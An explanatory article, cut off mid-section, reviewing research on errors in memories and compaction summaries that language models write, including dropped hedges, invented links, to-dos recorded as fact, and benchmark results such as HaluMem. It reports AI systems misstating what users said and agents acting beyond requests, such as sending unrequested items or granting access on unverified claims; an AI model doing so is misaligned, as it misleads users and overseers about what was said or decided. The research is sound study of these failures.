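# Errors in memory written by language models, and whether a second model pass catches them

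## What is model-written memory, and what counts as an error in it?

A language model generates text using what it learned in training and the text a system supplies for the current task, up to a length limit called the context window. Once a conversation ends, the model can't access it unless another program saves the contents and supplies them again. Model-written memory is one way to do this. A language model turns a conversation, document or task log into shorter text, which a system stores and gives to a model as background in a later session. The original material is the source of the memory, the model that shortens it is the writer, and each piece of text the writer proposes for storage is a memory write.

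Storage is cheap, and many systems also keep the full record, but that record is hard to use. Long records outgrow the context window. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory errors, uses simulated conversation histories that exceed a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for a single user. Even a history that fits adds cost and delay to every reply, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns developers in its *Compaction overview* that response quality degrades as a conversation grows. A raw record also holds many statements that later ones replaced, such as a deadline that has since moved. Some products let the model search old conversations for relevant passages, as Claude does alongside its written memory. But a short, current summary is easier to supply at the start of every session. The model then reads an account of what the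 user said, which can be wrong.

### Extraction, consolidation and compaction

Extraction turns a conversation or document into short stored statements. Suppose a user says, "I might move to Lyon in spring if the job comes through." A system that extracts personal facts might store "User is moving to Lyon in spring for a new job" and nothing else from the conversation. Google sells developers an extraction service, Memory Bank, for their own agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software). The developer chooses topics, such as personal information or preferences, and the service keeps only information that matches one of them, according to Google Cloud's *Generate memories*. The service also interprets what it keeps. In one of Google Cloud's illustrations, a user uploads a picture of a golden retriever with the words "This is my dog", and the service stores "My dog is a golden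 retriever", although the user never named the breed.

Consolidation merges new material into existing memories by rewriting them. If the user later mentions that the job fell through, the system has to find the Lyon entry and change or remove it. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, set the process out formally. At step t the agent holds a memory state Mₜ₋₁ and receives a new chunk of input cₜ. From these it generates a set of edits aₜ, which can write new entries, revise old ones or prune them. An ordinary program E then carries out the edits and produces the next state:

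Mₜ = E(Mₜ₋₁, aₜ)

E is deterministic, so any factual mistake introduced at this step comes from the edits the model wrote. A consolidated memory has two sources, the new chunk and the old memory, and the old memory is usually model-written too.

Compaction replaces an agent's long working history with a summary from which the agent continues. It matters most within one long task, such as when a programming agent has nearly filled its context window by reading files and running tests. Anthropic lets developers keep the most recent turns word for word while a summary replaces the older ones, and compact again when a conversation that already begins with a summary grows long. It also advises developers to write their own instructions "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs". OpenAI returns the result of compaction as an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to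 be human-interpretable", so developers cannot compare it with the history it replaces.

### What the makers of assistants document

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model wrote during conversations, mostly when a user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a newer system in which a background process reads many past conversations, synthesizes a picture of the user and revises it over time. In OpenAI's example, the system rewrites a memory of a trip to Singapore planned for July as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This keeps the memory up to date, but the date passing doesn't show that the user went. If the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the system has replaced an accurate record of a plan with a false claim that the trip happened.

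OpenAI evaluates this system by the replies it leads to, checking whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows preferences and accounts for elapsed time. These tests measure what users care about, but they reveal little about individual writes. Chen and colleagues point out that a wrong answer could come from a bad extraction, a bad update or a model that misused a correct memory. Yang and colleagues add that an answer can be right despite a bad write if the question did not involve that memory.

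Users can inspect and correct much of what assistants remember. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to correct the memory summary and see which past chats or files contributed to a reply, though it cautions that neither the summary nor the list of sources is complete. Claude saves its memory as separate topics during a conversation, whereas an earlier version produced a synthesis every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains how to read, edit and delete each topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* notes that a correction to one file carries into every later conversation, so a mistake must carry over too. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* covers facts that users ask Gemini to save, which they can edit or delete. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary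 to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in November that Google was adding a summary of what Gemini remembers, with similar controls.

None of the three companies describes, in its help pages for users, a step that compares each new memory with the conversation behind it before storing it, though such a step may exist. Anthropic mentions "safeguards" and "evaluations" for memory without giving details. The developer documentation is more specific. Google Cloud states that Memory Bank checks new memories for duplication and contradiction before merging them, and that it keeps earlier versions for inspection. But that check compares memories with other memories, so the mistaken Lyon entry would pass if nothing in the store conflicted with it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* warns that an agent may act on false stored information in later sessions, but it discusses this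 risk in connection with deliberate attacks, and its countermeasures are aimed at those.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a consolidation service for agents. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a model that reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past transcripts, then produces a new store. The original is left unchanged, so the developer can review the new store and discard it. Anthropic writes that the model "verifies" the old entries but doesn't explain how. Developers can also skip the review and let the process update memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

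In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. Neither the user nor a program can then check the memory for errors by comparing it with the chat.

### Kinds of error

A write is supported if its source establishes everything in it, and unsupported otherwise. "User said they might move to Lyon in spring, depending on a job" is supported. Variants of this made-up memory show the main ways a write can fail.

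- Invention adds something with no basis in the source: "User might move to Lyon in spring with their partner." The user mentioned no partner.
- Alteration replaces a detail with a different one: "User might move to Lille in spring if the job comes through."
- Unsupported combination joins separate pieces of information by a link that no source contains. Suppose an older memory records that the user's sister lives in Lyon. "User might move to Lyon to be near their sister" draws on two sound facts and makes up the motive.
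- Status loss keeps the claim but drops its hedge, attribution, condition or date, so that it reads as settled: "User is moving to Lyon in spring for a new job." Both "might" and "if the job comes through" have disappeared. Even the supported version is at some risk here, because "spring" without the date of the conversation will seem to mean next spring whenever a model reads it.
- Omission leaves out information in the source that a later task needs. "User is waiting to hear about a job" contains nothing false, but it is of little help when the user asks whether to renew a lease through the summer.

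Status loss and omission both come from leaving words out, but only status loss overstates what the user said. This happens when the writer drops only the "might" about the move, whereas if it omits the move altogether, the rest of the memory is still supported.

Researchers classify these errors somewhat differently. Chen and colleagues distinguish fabricated, erroneous, conflicting and missing information. Yang and colleagues use three classes, which they illustrate with the output of two existing memory agents: corruption (which corresponds to alteration), omission, and hallucination (here called invention). In the example of corruption, an agent placed Voltaire in the 17th century although the input associated him with the 18th. In the example of omission, a memory lacked the dates of a split and a reunification. In the example of hallucination, a memory contained a statement about a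 man named John W. Ingram that neither the input nor the earlier memory supported. Neither scheme has a separate class for status loss, so a study may count a lost "might" as another kind of error or not count it at all.

Whether a memory counts as an error also depends on how closely it must match its source. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user reports a new fascination with parrots and adds that it "made me reconsider my previous dislike for them". The system stored "Dislikes parrots", which is plainly wrong. The benchmark's answer key gives "Likes parrots" as the correct memory, but a strict reader could object that reconsidering a dislike is not the same as liking.

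### Faithfulness and truth

All of these errors concern the relation between a memory and its source. Chen and colleagues draw on an established distinction between faithfulness, which is agreement with the given text, and factual correctness, which is agreement with the world. If the user misread the job advertisement and the post is really in Lille, "User might move to Lyon" is faithful even though the user was mistaken. If the user later gets the job and moves, "User is moving to Lyon" will have turned out true, but it was unfaithful because the writer had no basis for it at the time. A checker that has only the source can judge faithfulness but not factual correctness.

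A memory that keeps the attribution, such as "User said the job is in Lyon", remains correct even if the job is elsewhere, and it shows a later reader who made the claim. Attribution also matters because a conversation has two speakers. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive, the user names Linda and Joseph instead, and the memory system stores Mark. A checker that only looked for a matching passage would find one, because Mark's name appears in the assistant's mistake.

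### The second pass

A second pass, or re-evaluation, is a further model call that judges text a model has already written. The judging model is the checker. It may be the same model as the writer or a different one, and it usually receives the new memory beside its source and then accepts, corrects or rejects it. (The term checker also covers ordinary programs that do the same job by fixed rules.)

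A checker can compare a memory with its source in two directions. It can look in the source for the basis of each claim in the memory, which could catch "is moving" where the user said "might". It can also look in the memory for each important item in the source, which could reveal that the move is missing. Neither check is enough alone. An empty memory passes the first because it contains no claims, and a verbatim copy of the conversation passes both but defeats the purpose of writing a memory. Yang and colleagues guard against copying with a separate score, equal to one minus the ratio of the final memory's length to the total input length.

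The second direction is also harder to specify. A memory contains a limited number of claims, and each either has a basis or lacks one. But which parts of the source are important depends on future tasks, so the checker has to predict those tasks, much as the writer did.

Consolidation complicates the comparison because the updated memory has two sources, the old memory and the new chunk. Yang and colleagues built a verifier from a language model whose weights stay fixed. It checks whether the update covers the important information in the new chunk, whether it preserves what was valid in the old memory, and whether everything new or changed is supported by either source. It reads only the new chunk, the proposed edits and the entries that those edits touch or retrieve, rather than the whole store. It combines its judgments into a score between 0 and 1, which Yang and colleagues use to train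 the model that writes the memory. They use the score partly to rank alternative edits, because its absolute value may be poorly calibrated. A safeguard that must accept or reject a single memory has no alternatives to rank, so it needs a threshold.

### Two measures of a checker

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported memory writes it lets through. Its retention is the share of supported writes it keeps. The following counts are invented for illustration.

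| | Supported writes | Unsupported writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Checker rejects | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Here the false acceptance rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%, and retention is 855 out of 900, or 95%. Both rates are needed because it is easy to perfect one at the expense of the other. A checker that rejects everything, for example, has a false acceptance rate of zero but retains nothing. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because a checker that accepted all 1,000 writes would score 90%, close to this checker's 91.5%.

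The share of stored memories that are unsupported also depends on the writer, so it can't be calculated from these rates alone. In the table, unsupported writes fall from 10% of what the writer proposed to about 4.5% of what the system stores (40 of 895). If half of the writer's proposals were unsupported, the same checker would accept 475 supported and 200 unsupported writes out of 1,000, and about 30% of the stored memories would be unsupported. These figures exclude omissions, because a fact that the writer never wrote down is not among the 1,000 writes. Counting omissions requires a separate list of what was worth keeping from the source.

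## How does rewriting turn a sound record into a wrong one?

In the Lyon example, an accurate remark became a false memory when the writer shortened it. Researchers have collected real before-and-after pairs that show several ways this happens. They know less about why models do it, and most of the proposed explanations have not been tested on memory writing.

### Lost hedges, attributions and dates

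A radiology report described extra space behind a patient's breastbone and gave a chronic lung disease as one of the possible explanations. When asked for a paraphrase, the model Qwen3 8B attributed the space to the disease outright. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword sentences from radiology reports and scientific papers, then used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse on the radiology sentences. None of these tasks involved memory, but a model writing a memory must also restate claims without changing how certain they sound.

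Rewriting may be especially likely to remove hedges from casual speech, the style people mostly use with assistants. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos tended to lose conversational hedges but preserved formal ones better.

The main tests in Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) used two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from conversations and store them for agents. Kwon wrote four sessions in which someone mentions early on that a colleague, Alice, has become an administrator, and the conversation then moves to other topics. Alice later loses that role, but in a session that the memory system is never given. Both products stored the promotion as a settled fact in all four sessions. The mem0 record began "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", which at least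 gives a reader some idea of its age, while LangMem's record dated the promotion only as "last week".

Kwon then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use these records to decide requests for access. The model could grant a request, deny it or escalate it as undecidable. It wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0's records and 75% with LangMem's. When the session also included the news that Alice had lost the role, both products recorded the change and the model wrongly granted nothing. Part of the failure is therefore that the records were out of date, but the rewriting made it worse by removing signs that the claim was only a passing remark. Those signs might have prompted the model to check.

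The choice of extraction model made little difference. Kwon ran mem0 with four extraction models on five wordings of the promotion, and each model stored at least four of the five without any marker of uncertainty. The original remarks were casual rather than tentative, although Kwon calls them hedged. "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", for example, expresses no doubt. The result therefore shows that the products record offhand remarks as flat facts, but it is little evidence of how they handle real hedges.

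In a smaller test that did use real hedges, Kwon gave claims about twelve people to Zep, a service that stores facts as a network of dated relationships. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it turned a rumor of a promotion ("rumor has it") into a plain statement in 11 of 12 cases and dropped the source of an attributed claim in all 12. It kept the original remark next to the rewritten fact, so a reader could still look up the hedge.

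These losses matter because agents respond to the wording of a memory. Kwon put the same false claim about Alice into the prompts of five models, changing only its wording.

| Wording of the false claim | Wrongly granted requests, range across five models |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user who "states" it | 47–81% |
| "Reportedly" an admin | 68–81% |
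| "Probably" an admin | 0–40% |
| "Rumor has it" that she is an admin | 0–40% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

The 81% is the rate for an agent that fully accepts the claim, and it depends on the mix of requests in the test. Most hedges lowered the rate sharply, but "reportedly" had almost no effect. Attribution alone also did little, except with Claude Haiku 4.5, so an agent may act on "User said the job is in Lyon" just as it would on the bare claim. Stronger models handle hedges better. GPT-5.4, the most capable model Kwon tried, wrongly granted only 5% of requests on average when the claim came as hearsay.

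The models' stated reasons suggest that they fail in different ways. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B tended to restate "reportedly an admin" as "an admin" while reasoning, dropping a hedge that was still in the stored record. Claude Sonnet usually noted that the claim was unverified but granted the request anyway. Kwon sorted these explanations by keyword, and a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached the decision.

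A second source solved the problem in Kwon's setting. Three models decided every request correctly when they were given a staff directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer and told to check the memory against it. When told to distrust the memory but given no directory, all five models escalated everything, even when the memory was right. The directory was reliable by design, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the second source is also out of date. Kwon's scenarios are all constructed, so they don't show how often such failures occur in real use.

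Some hedges and attributions are lost because of the instructions given to the model that writes the memory. Kwon's default extraction prompt asked for "short standalone statements" that a later agent "can rely on", which makes it hard to record a rumor as a rumor. Telling the extraction model to keep hedges and attributions cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%, while confident statements stayed confident. Belem and colleagues had less success with a similar instruction for rewriting scientific findings. Shifts toward more and less certainty roughly balanced out, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

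### Facts joined by a link the source lacks

Sharon Brown is a character in the simulated conversations of HaluMem, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues. In her history, she aspires to establish a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. A memory writer turned this into the claim that she "is actively building" the academy with her network's support for the project. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, present this as an unedited example of two errors in one sentence. The memory writer recorded her hope as work already under way, and her network's general support as support for the academy.

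The second error is easy to overlook because both of the facts being connected are in the source. Liu and Zhao handle such cases by listing everything that must hold for a memory to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved, that the user got a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. Strong evidence for the first two can't make up for a lack of evidence for the third.

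Their other examples come from conversations between friends. Tim says that he is learning the violin, and elsewhere, when a friend asks how long he has been playing the piano again, he answers about four months. The memory reads "Tim has been learning to play the violin for about four months". Sam is learning to draw, enjoys expressing himself through writing and is frustrated with a new phone. In the memory, drawing is his new form of self-expression and he is frustrated with his progress at it. Almost every word in these memories has a basis in the conversation, but some details are attached to the wrong instrument or hobby.

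An edit that changes an event's status can be just as small. One speaker has swapped a car's engine and modified its suspension, and is now "learning about" body modifications, but the stored memory lists body modifications among the work already done. Another speaker will "continue" a collaboration with the musician Frank Ocean, which is described as "new" in the memory. The source contradicts this last memory but only fails to support the others.

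The violin example also shows that whether a memory is judged correct can depend on the evidence used to check it. Liu and Zhao had models label each memory twice, first against only the passages the writer cited and then against a wider selection of the earlier conversation. The violin memory passed the first check and failed the second. Each label came from two model assessments, with a further blinded judgment where they disagreed, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of labels.

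Compression probably encourages these combinations. Two facts take less space in one sentence than in two, but joining them requires a connection, and words such as "because" and "despite" add claims about how the facts are related. This explanation fits the examples, though Liu and Zhao didn't test it.

### Reasoning recorded as fact

Summaries for agents have another source of error, because the instructions for writing them often call for more than a record. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) covers 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, 21 of which call for decisions or next steps. The prompt in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, includes "What remains to be done (clear next steps)", and the one in Google's Gemini CLI includes the current plan. The survey does not include systems with unpublished prompts, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

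A list of next steps is useful to an agent that is about to lose most of its history, but the summarizing model has to work out any steps that the agent or user hasn't already settled. Its conclusions then appear in the same document as the results of past actions. In one system, Hermes Agent, every summary includes a notice to treat it "as background reference, NOT as active instructions".

Min and Chen measured how much of this material has a source. They ran the open-source agent system OpenClaw, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and summarizer, on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. They ran each task three times, which produced 667 summaries. A judge model then checked all 26,881 entries against the apps' outputs and the previous summary.

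| Section of the summary | Entries | Share judged unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All sections | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The contrast between copied identifiers and inferred to-dos is large, but the shares of unsupported entries are too high. In a separate sample of decisions and to-dos, the judge counted only 64% of the supported entries as supported, so Min and Chen call their figures upper bounds. They also excluded the user's instruction from the permitted sources because the agent could still read it after compaction. An entry that accurately repeats the user's request can therefore count as unsupported, which helps explain the 86.1%.

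In the same sample, unsupported entries were almost as likely to be correct as supported ones (90.6% versus 92.2%), where "correct" means that following the entry would break none of the task's checks. A next step that the summarizer worked out for itself is usually sensible. The few unsupported entries that are wrong are risky because nothing in the summary distinguishes them from established facts.

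To see how those entries affected the runs, Min and Chen had language models trace each failed run back to the action that caused the failure. They excluded nine runs of a task whose official solution was faulty, which left 35. In 29 of these, the action followed a specific entry in the summary. App outputs supported only four of those 29 entries and contradicted three. A second, independent round of tracing gave the same result for every run on whether the action followed an entry. The failures cluster in a few kinds of task, but when Min and Chen counted each combination of task type and failure pattern once, 15 of 19 still followed an entry.

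In the most common pattern, seen in 15 runs, the summary restated an instruction in a way that changed its meaning. In one task, the user wanted the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a to-do to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In five runs, the summary added a deliverable the user hadn't requested. For example, a user asked for a refund of a payment, the summary added a step to report the resulting transaction, and the agent submitted a transaction number as the answer to a task that required no answer. In another three runs, the agent acted on an entry that the apps' outputs contradicted, such as a wrong total for payments to a roommate.

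Even when a mistake can be traced to an entry, the agent might have made it without that entry. In another case, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed the answer for meditation to no. The summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the line in two of three runs but succeeded in the third, which had the same entry. When Min and Chen removed unsupported entries before the agent saw the summary, all three runs succeeded. The entry seems to have made the mistake more likely, but not certain.

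Only about a fifth of unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, but the summarizer kept writing new ones, so each summary contained around four unsupported ones. The unsupported share of all entries fell from 29.2% in first summaries to 12.6% from the third onward. This may not be an improvement, because the previous summary counts as a source, so an invented entry counts as supported once a later summary repeats it. Agents that store general lessons from their work face a related risk, since they may apply a lesson well beyond the task that prompted it.

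### Filling gaps with the likely

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, so it produces text that is likely to follow what came before. A detail can be likely because the source establishes it or because such details usually go together. For example, people who take a job in another city often move there for the job. A model writing about a user's move and new job may therefore say that the user moved because of the job, even though the user gave no reason. This account is plausible, but the research behind it mostly concerns tasks other than rewriting memory records.

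The most developed theory comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that a model can make false statements even if its training data contain no errors. The proof links writing true statements to the easier task of recognizing them:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from false ones in an even mix of the two. The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible false ones, which is tiny for a birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. Where the facts follow no pattern, the model can't separate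 true from false, so it must often be wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts errors on at least about a fifth of birthday questions.

This result covers models after their first stage of training. A model could still avoid errors by declining to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that later training discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess has some chance of a point. The same scoring favors specific answers, such as "September 30" over "sometime in autumn". The incentive follows from simple math, but Kalai and colleagues did not test experimentally whether such grading causes models to invent details.

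Applying the theory to memory takes a further inference. Kalai and colleagues deal mainly with facts that a model failed to learn in training, whereas a model writing a memory has the source in its prompt. The two situations become similar only when the source leaves something out, such as the date of a trip or the reason for a choice. The model can leave that gap in the memory, much as it can answer "I don't know" to a question. If developers score memory by the replies it leads to, as OpenAI does, a lucky guess could raise the score where a gap would not. No experiment described here tests whether this scoring makes models guess more when they write memories.

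Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied a case closer to rewriting, in which the prompt contains the decisive information but the model's answer contradicts it. In one of their examples, the prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein, because text about relativity mentions him so often. Across 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its settings. Missing knowledge can't explain all of these errors, because many occurred even when the model correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact.

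Hu and colleagues explain this by how often the two associations occur in training data. Their mathematical model shows that a sufficiently common association can outweigh the correct one, but the derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. That is close to assuming that the evidence doesn't affect the model's answer. The experiments establish that the behavior occurs, but the researchers did not observe its cause inside the model. They also used forced choices designed to trigger the error, so the error rates don't apply to memory writing, where a model can copy what the source says.

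The only direct tests on rewriting come from Belem and colleagues, and they concern lost hedges rather than added facts. They found no meaningful relation between the changes in certainty and the views the models gave when asked about each scientific claim, so the models don't seem to be strengthening claims they already believe. Random variation in word choice isn't the cause either, because the models distorted certainty more often when they always chose the most probable next word. Most of the additional changes made claims sound surer, which is consistent with confident wording being more probable but doesn't prove it.

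Two other explanations remain open. Models may have picked up habits from particular kinds of writing, such as science news, which tends to drop hedges. These habits probably don't explain the whole effect, because human-written news versions of the same findings changed certainty in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44% to 75% for the models, though the comparison is loose because the human writers may have had more context. Later training may also favor answers that sound decisive. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which models came to prefer confident wording after training on human ratings, but that work covered question answering rather than rewriting.

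Developers can tell a model that writes memories not to fill gaps. The extraction rules in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents' long-term memory, forbid storing the assistant's speculation or treating the premise of a question as a fact. A user who asks "is my shoe broken?" should not end up with a memory that the shoe is broken. But a ban on all additions would also block useful ones. In one of Kwon's tests, mem0 turned "last Friday" into "around June 19, 2026", a date that the speaker never gave. That date was a Friday, and without some such conversion the memory would soon have been useless. The model has to add what the source implies without adding what is merely likely, and the same fluent sentence can contain both.

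## How often do models write a wrong memory?

Published error rates for model-written memory range from less than 1% to more than 90%, mostly because researchers count different things. In one test, a memory system called Memobase made a wrong update in 0.6% of the cases where it should have revised a memory, and failed to record the change at all in another 94%.

### HaluMem

Those figures come from HaluMem, which Chen and colleagues designed to test each stage of a memory system separately. This requires knowing exactly what a system should have stored, so they began by inventing 20 users, scripting how each user's career, health and tastes would change over the years, and listing the memories that each event should leave behind. They then generated conversations to match. In some of these, the assistant says something false about the user and the user doesn't react, which tests whether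 the system stores the assistant's mistake. Language models wrote the reference memories and questions. Human annotators checked 700 sessions, more than half of the shorter version of the benchmark, and judged 95.7% of the material correct.

The shorter version, HaluMem-Medium, has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. HaluMem-Long tests the same memories but adds unrelated exchanges, such as math problems, until each history reaches about a million tokens. Both versions include three tests, all graded by GPT-4o:

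- Extraction: Recall is the share of reference memories that the system captured. Accuracy is the average score of the entries it stored, with full credit if the conversation or reference list supports everything in an entry, half credit if it supports only part, and none otherwise.
- Updating: For each memory that should have changed, GPT-4o reads the ten most relevant stored entries and labels the update correct, wrong or missed.
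- Question answering: GPT-4o answers questions using the 20 most relevant memories.

| System (HaluMem-Medium) | Recall | Accuracy | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 0.4% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 0.4% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 0.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 1.2% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
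| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Zep has no extraction scores because it offers no way to list the memories from one session. A sixth system, a variant of Mem0, scored within two points of Mem0 on each of these measures. MemOS did best overall, and some of the HaluMem researchers also developed it.

Omissions were very common. Every system except MemOS missed more than half of the updates, and those with a recall score also missed more than half of the reference memories. Chen and colleagues attribute most missed updates to earlier omissions, since a system can't update a memory it never stored. If the old memory was stored, a missed update leaves it in place as if it were still true.

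Wrong updates look rare, but Chen and colleagues warn that the systems attempted few updates. Counting only the updates made, the error rate rises to about 7% for Supermemory and 10% for Memobase but stays below 2% for the others.

The accuracy scores are only a rough guide to how often systems invent memories. Because of the half credit, Mem0's score of 60.9% means that anywhere from 39% to 78% of its entries could contain something unsupported. Accuracy was between 86% and 92% for entries on subjects that the reference list covered, but the published counts imply that the remaining entries scored only about 4% to 15%. Systems may invent a lot when they go beyond the list, or GPT-4o may have marked down accurate details because the list left them out. The results don't settle which explanation is right, because the human annotators checked the benchmark's own memories and questions rather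 than these grades.

The share of the assistant's false remarks that a system stored is a clearer measure of one kind of error. MemOS stored 55% of them and Memobase only 19%, but Memobase also stored few of the true memories. With the unrelated material in HaluMem-Long, Mem0 almost stopped writing entries and its recall fell to 3.2%, while MemOS wrote 39% more entries than before and its accuracy fell to 43.8%.

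Newer systems miss fewer memories. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes MOSAIC, which uses the model Qwen3.5-Plus. On HaluMem-Medium, MOSAIC captured 83.9% of the reference memories, with an accuracy of 72.0%. It got 2.9% of the required updates wrong, more than any of the original systems. On HaluMem-Long, it captured 90.7% of the reference memories, but its accuracy fell to 37.3%.

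*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest accuracy, using a system that stores facts, events and procedures separately. On HaluMem-Medium, the system reached 90.5% recall and 89.5% accuracy. It missed 28.9% of updates, while the system that Yang and colleagues trained with their verifier missed 48.6%. But Ha and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write the memories and GPT-4.1 to grade them. When they repeated the test with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, accuracy was 74.5%, and more than half of the apparent gain over the original systems disappeared.

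### Errors of writing and errors of reading

Ha and colleagues also tried to determine whether wrong answers came from writing the memory, retrieving it or reasoning from it. They sampled 300 wrong answers that existing systems gave on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and had GPT-5.2 assign each one to one of these stages. When the conversation contained no answer and the system should have declined to give one, GPT-5.2 assigned 97.7% of errors to writing. When the conversation did contain the answer, it assigned 63.8% to retrieval.

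Both figures depend on the order of GPT-5.2's checks. For questions with an answer, it first looked for that answer in the retrieved memories. If the answer was there, GPT-5.2 attributed the error either to retrieval, for supplying misleading material alongside the answer, or to the model's reasoning. If the answer was missing from the retrieved memories but present in the full store, GPT-5.2 classed the error as a retrieval error. If the answer appeared only in the original conversation, it classed the error as a writing error. Some of the 63.8% may therefore be cases in which the model was given the right memory but used another.

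For questions without an answer, GPT-5.2 checked the full store first and assigned the error to writing if any entry, even a loosely related one, could plausibly have led to the model's answer. This is a serious problem because retrieved memories come from the store, so an error can be assigned to writing even when the model misread an accurate memory. In an example from the grading instructions, a model retrieves the facts that a user exercises and had a health check-up, then states that the user's blood type is O+. Ha and colleagues call this a retrieval error, but the check-up memory is also in the store, so the earlier check could have assigned the error to writing. The 97.7% therefore doesn't measure how many of these errors came from false memories. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the detailed labels, but their agreement doesn't justify the order of the checks.

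A different procedure can attribute more of the failures to the final answer. *MemDoctor* (2026) had a model read the whole record of a failed question at once and name the faulty stage. In its first diagnoses of 215 failures, the model named the final answer 74% of the time. Repairs based on these diagnoses fixed 32% of the failures on questions that weren't yes-or-no, about the same as having the model answer again step by step (31%). Checking one stage at a time raised the share fixed to 60%, which suggests that many of the faults occurred before the final answer.

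A more direct test is to give the model correct memories and see whether it still fails. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Route to Remember*, using Qwen3.5-9B and the histories of eight HaluMem-Long users. The model answered 51.9% of questions correctly with memories it had extracted itself and 64.0% with the reference memories, so correct memories removed only about a quarter of its errors. The score rose from 18.1% to 57.4% on questions about facts that had changed over time, but didn't improve on questions that applied a user's known preferences to a new situation. The model is small, and because the grading gave no partial credit, some of the remaining errors may be partly correct answers.

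Larger models misread correct information as well. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put every fact needed to answer 306 questions into the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model still failed 36 questions, nine of which it answered correctly but in the wrong format. Judge models attributed 16 failures to DeepSeek using an outdated or incomplete version of a fact when the current one was also in the prompt. Human annotators tended to blame this cause less often. *Conversational Hallucination Drift* (Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya) had three people label the results for 500 questions and also found invented answers where the prompt contained the right one.

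The share of errors that come from reading memories depends on the questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether memory makes agents too agreeable, found that 61–62% of errors in three systems occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), where agents need remembered details to operate software, failed retrieval was the largest category, but unused memories accounted for a larger share of failures in stronger systems. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) found few reading errors, but its questions are easy once the right memory is available. For example, given a memory that Sylas draws maps only after a negotiation, the system must answer whether he would draw one after meditating.

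### Errors in compaction

Tests of conversational memory mostly use older or smaller models. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested twelve recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on compaction. The researchers used 200 search, programming and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped each task partway through, had each model shorten the history to about 10% of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original successful run had needed.

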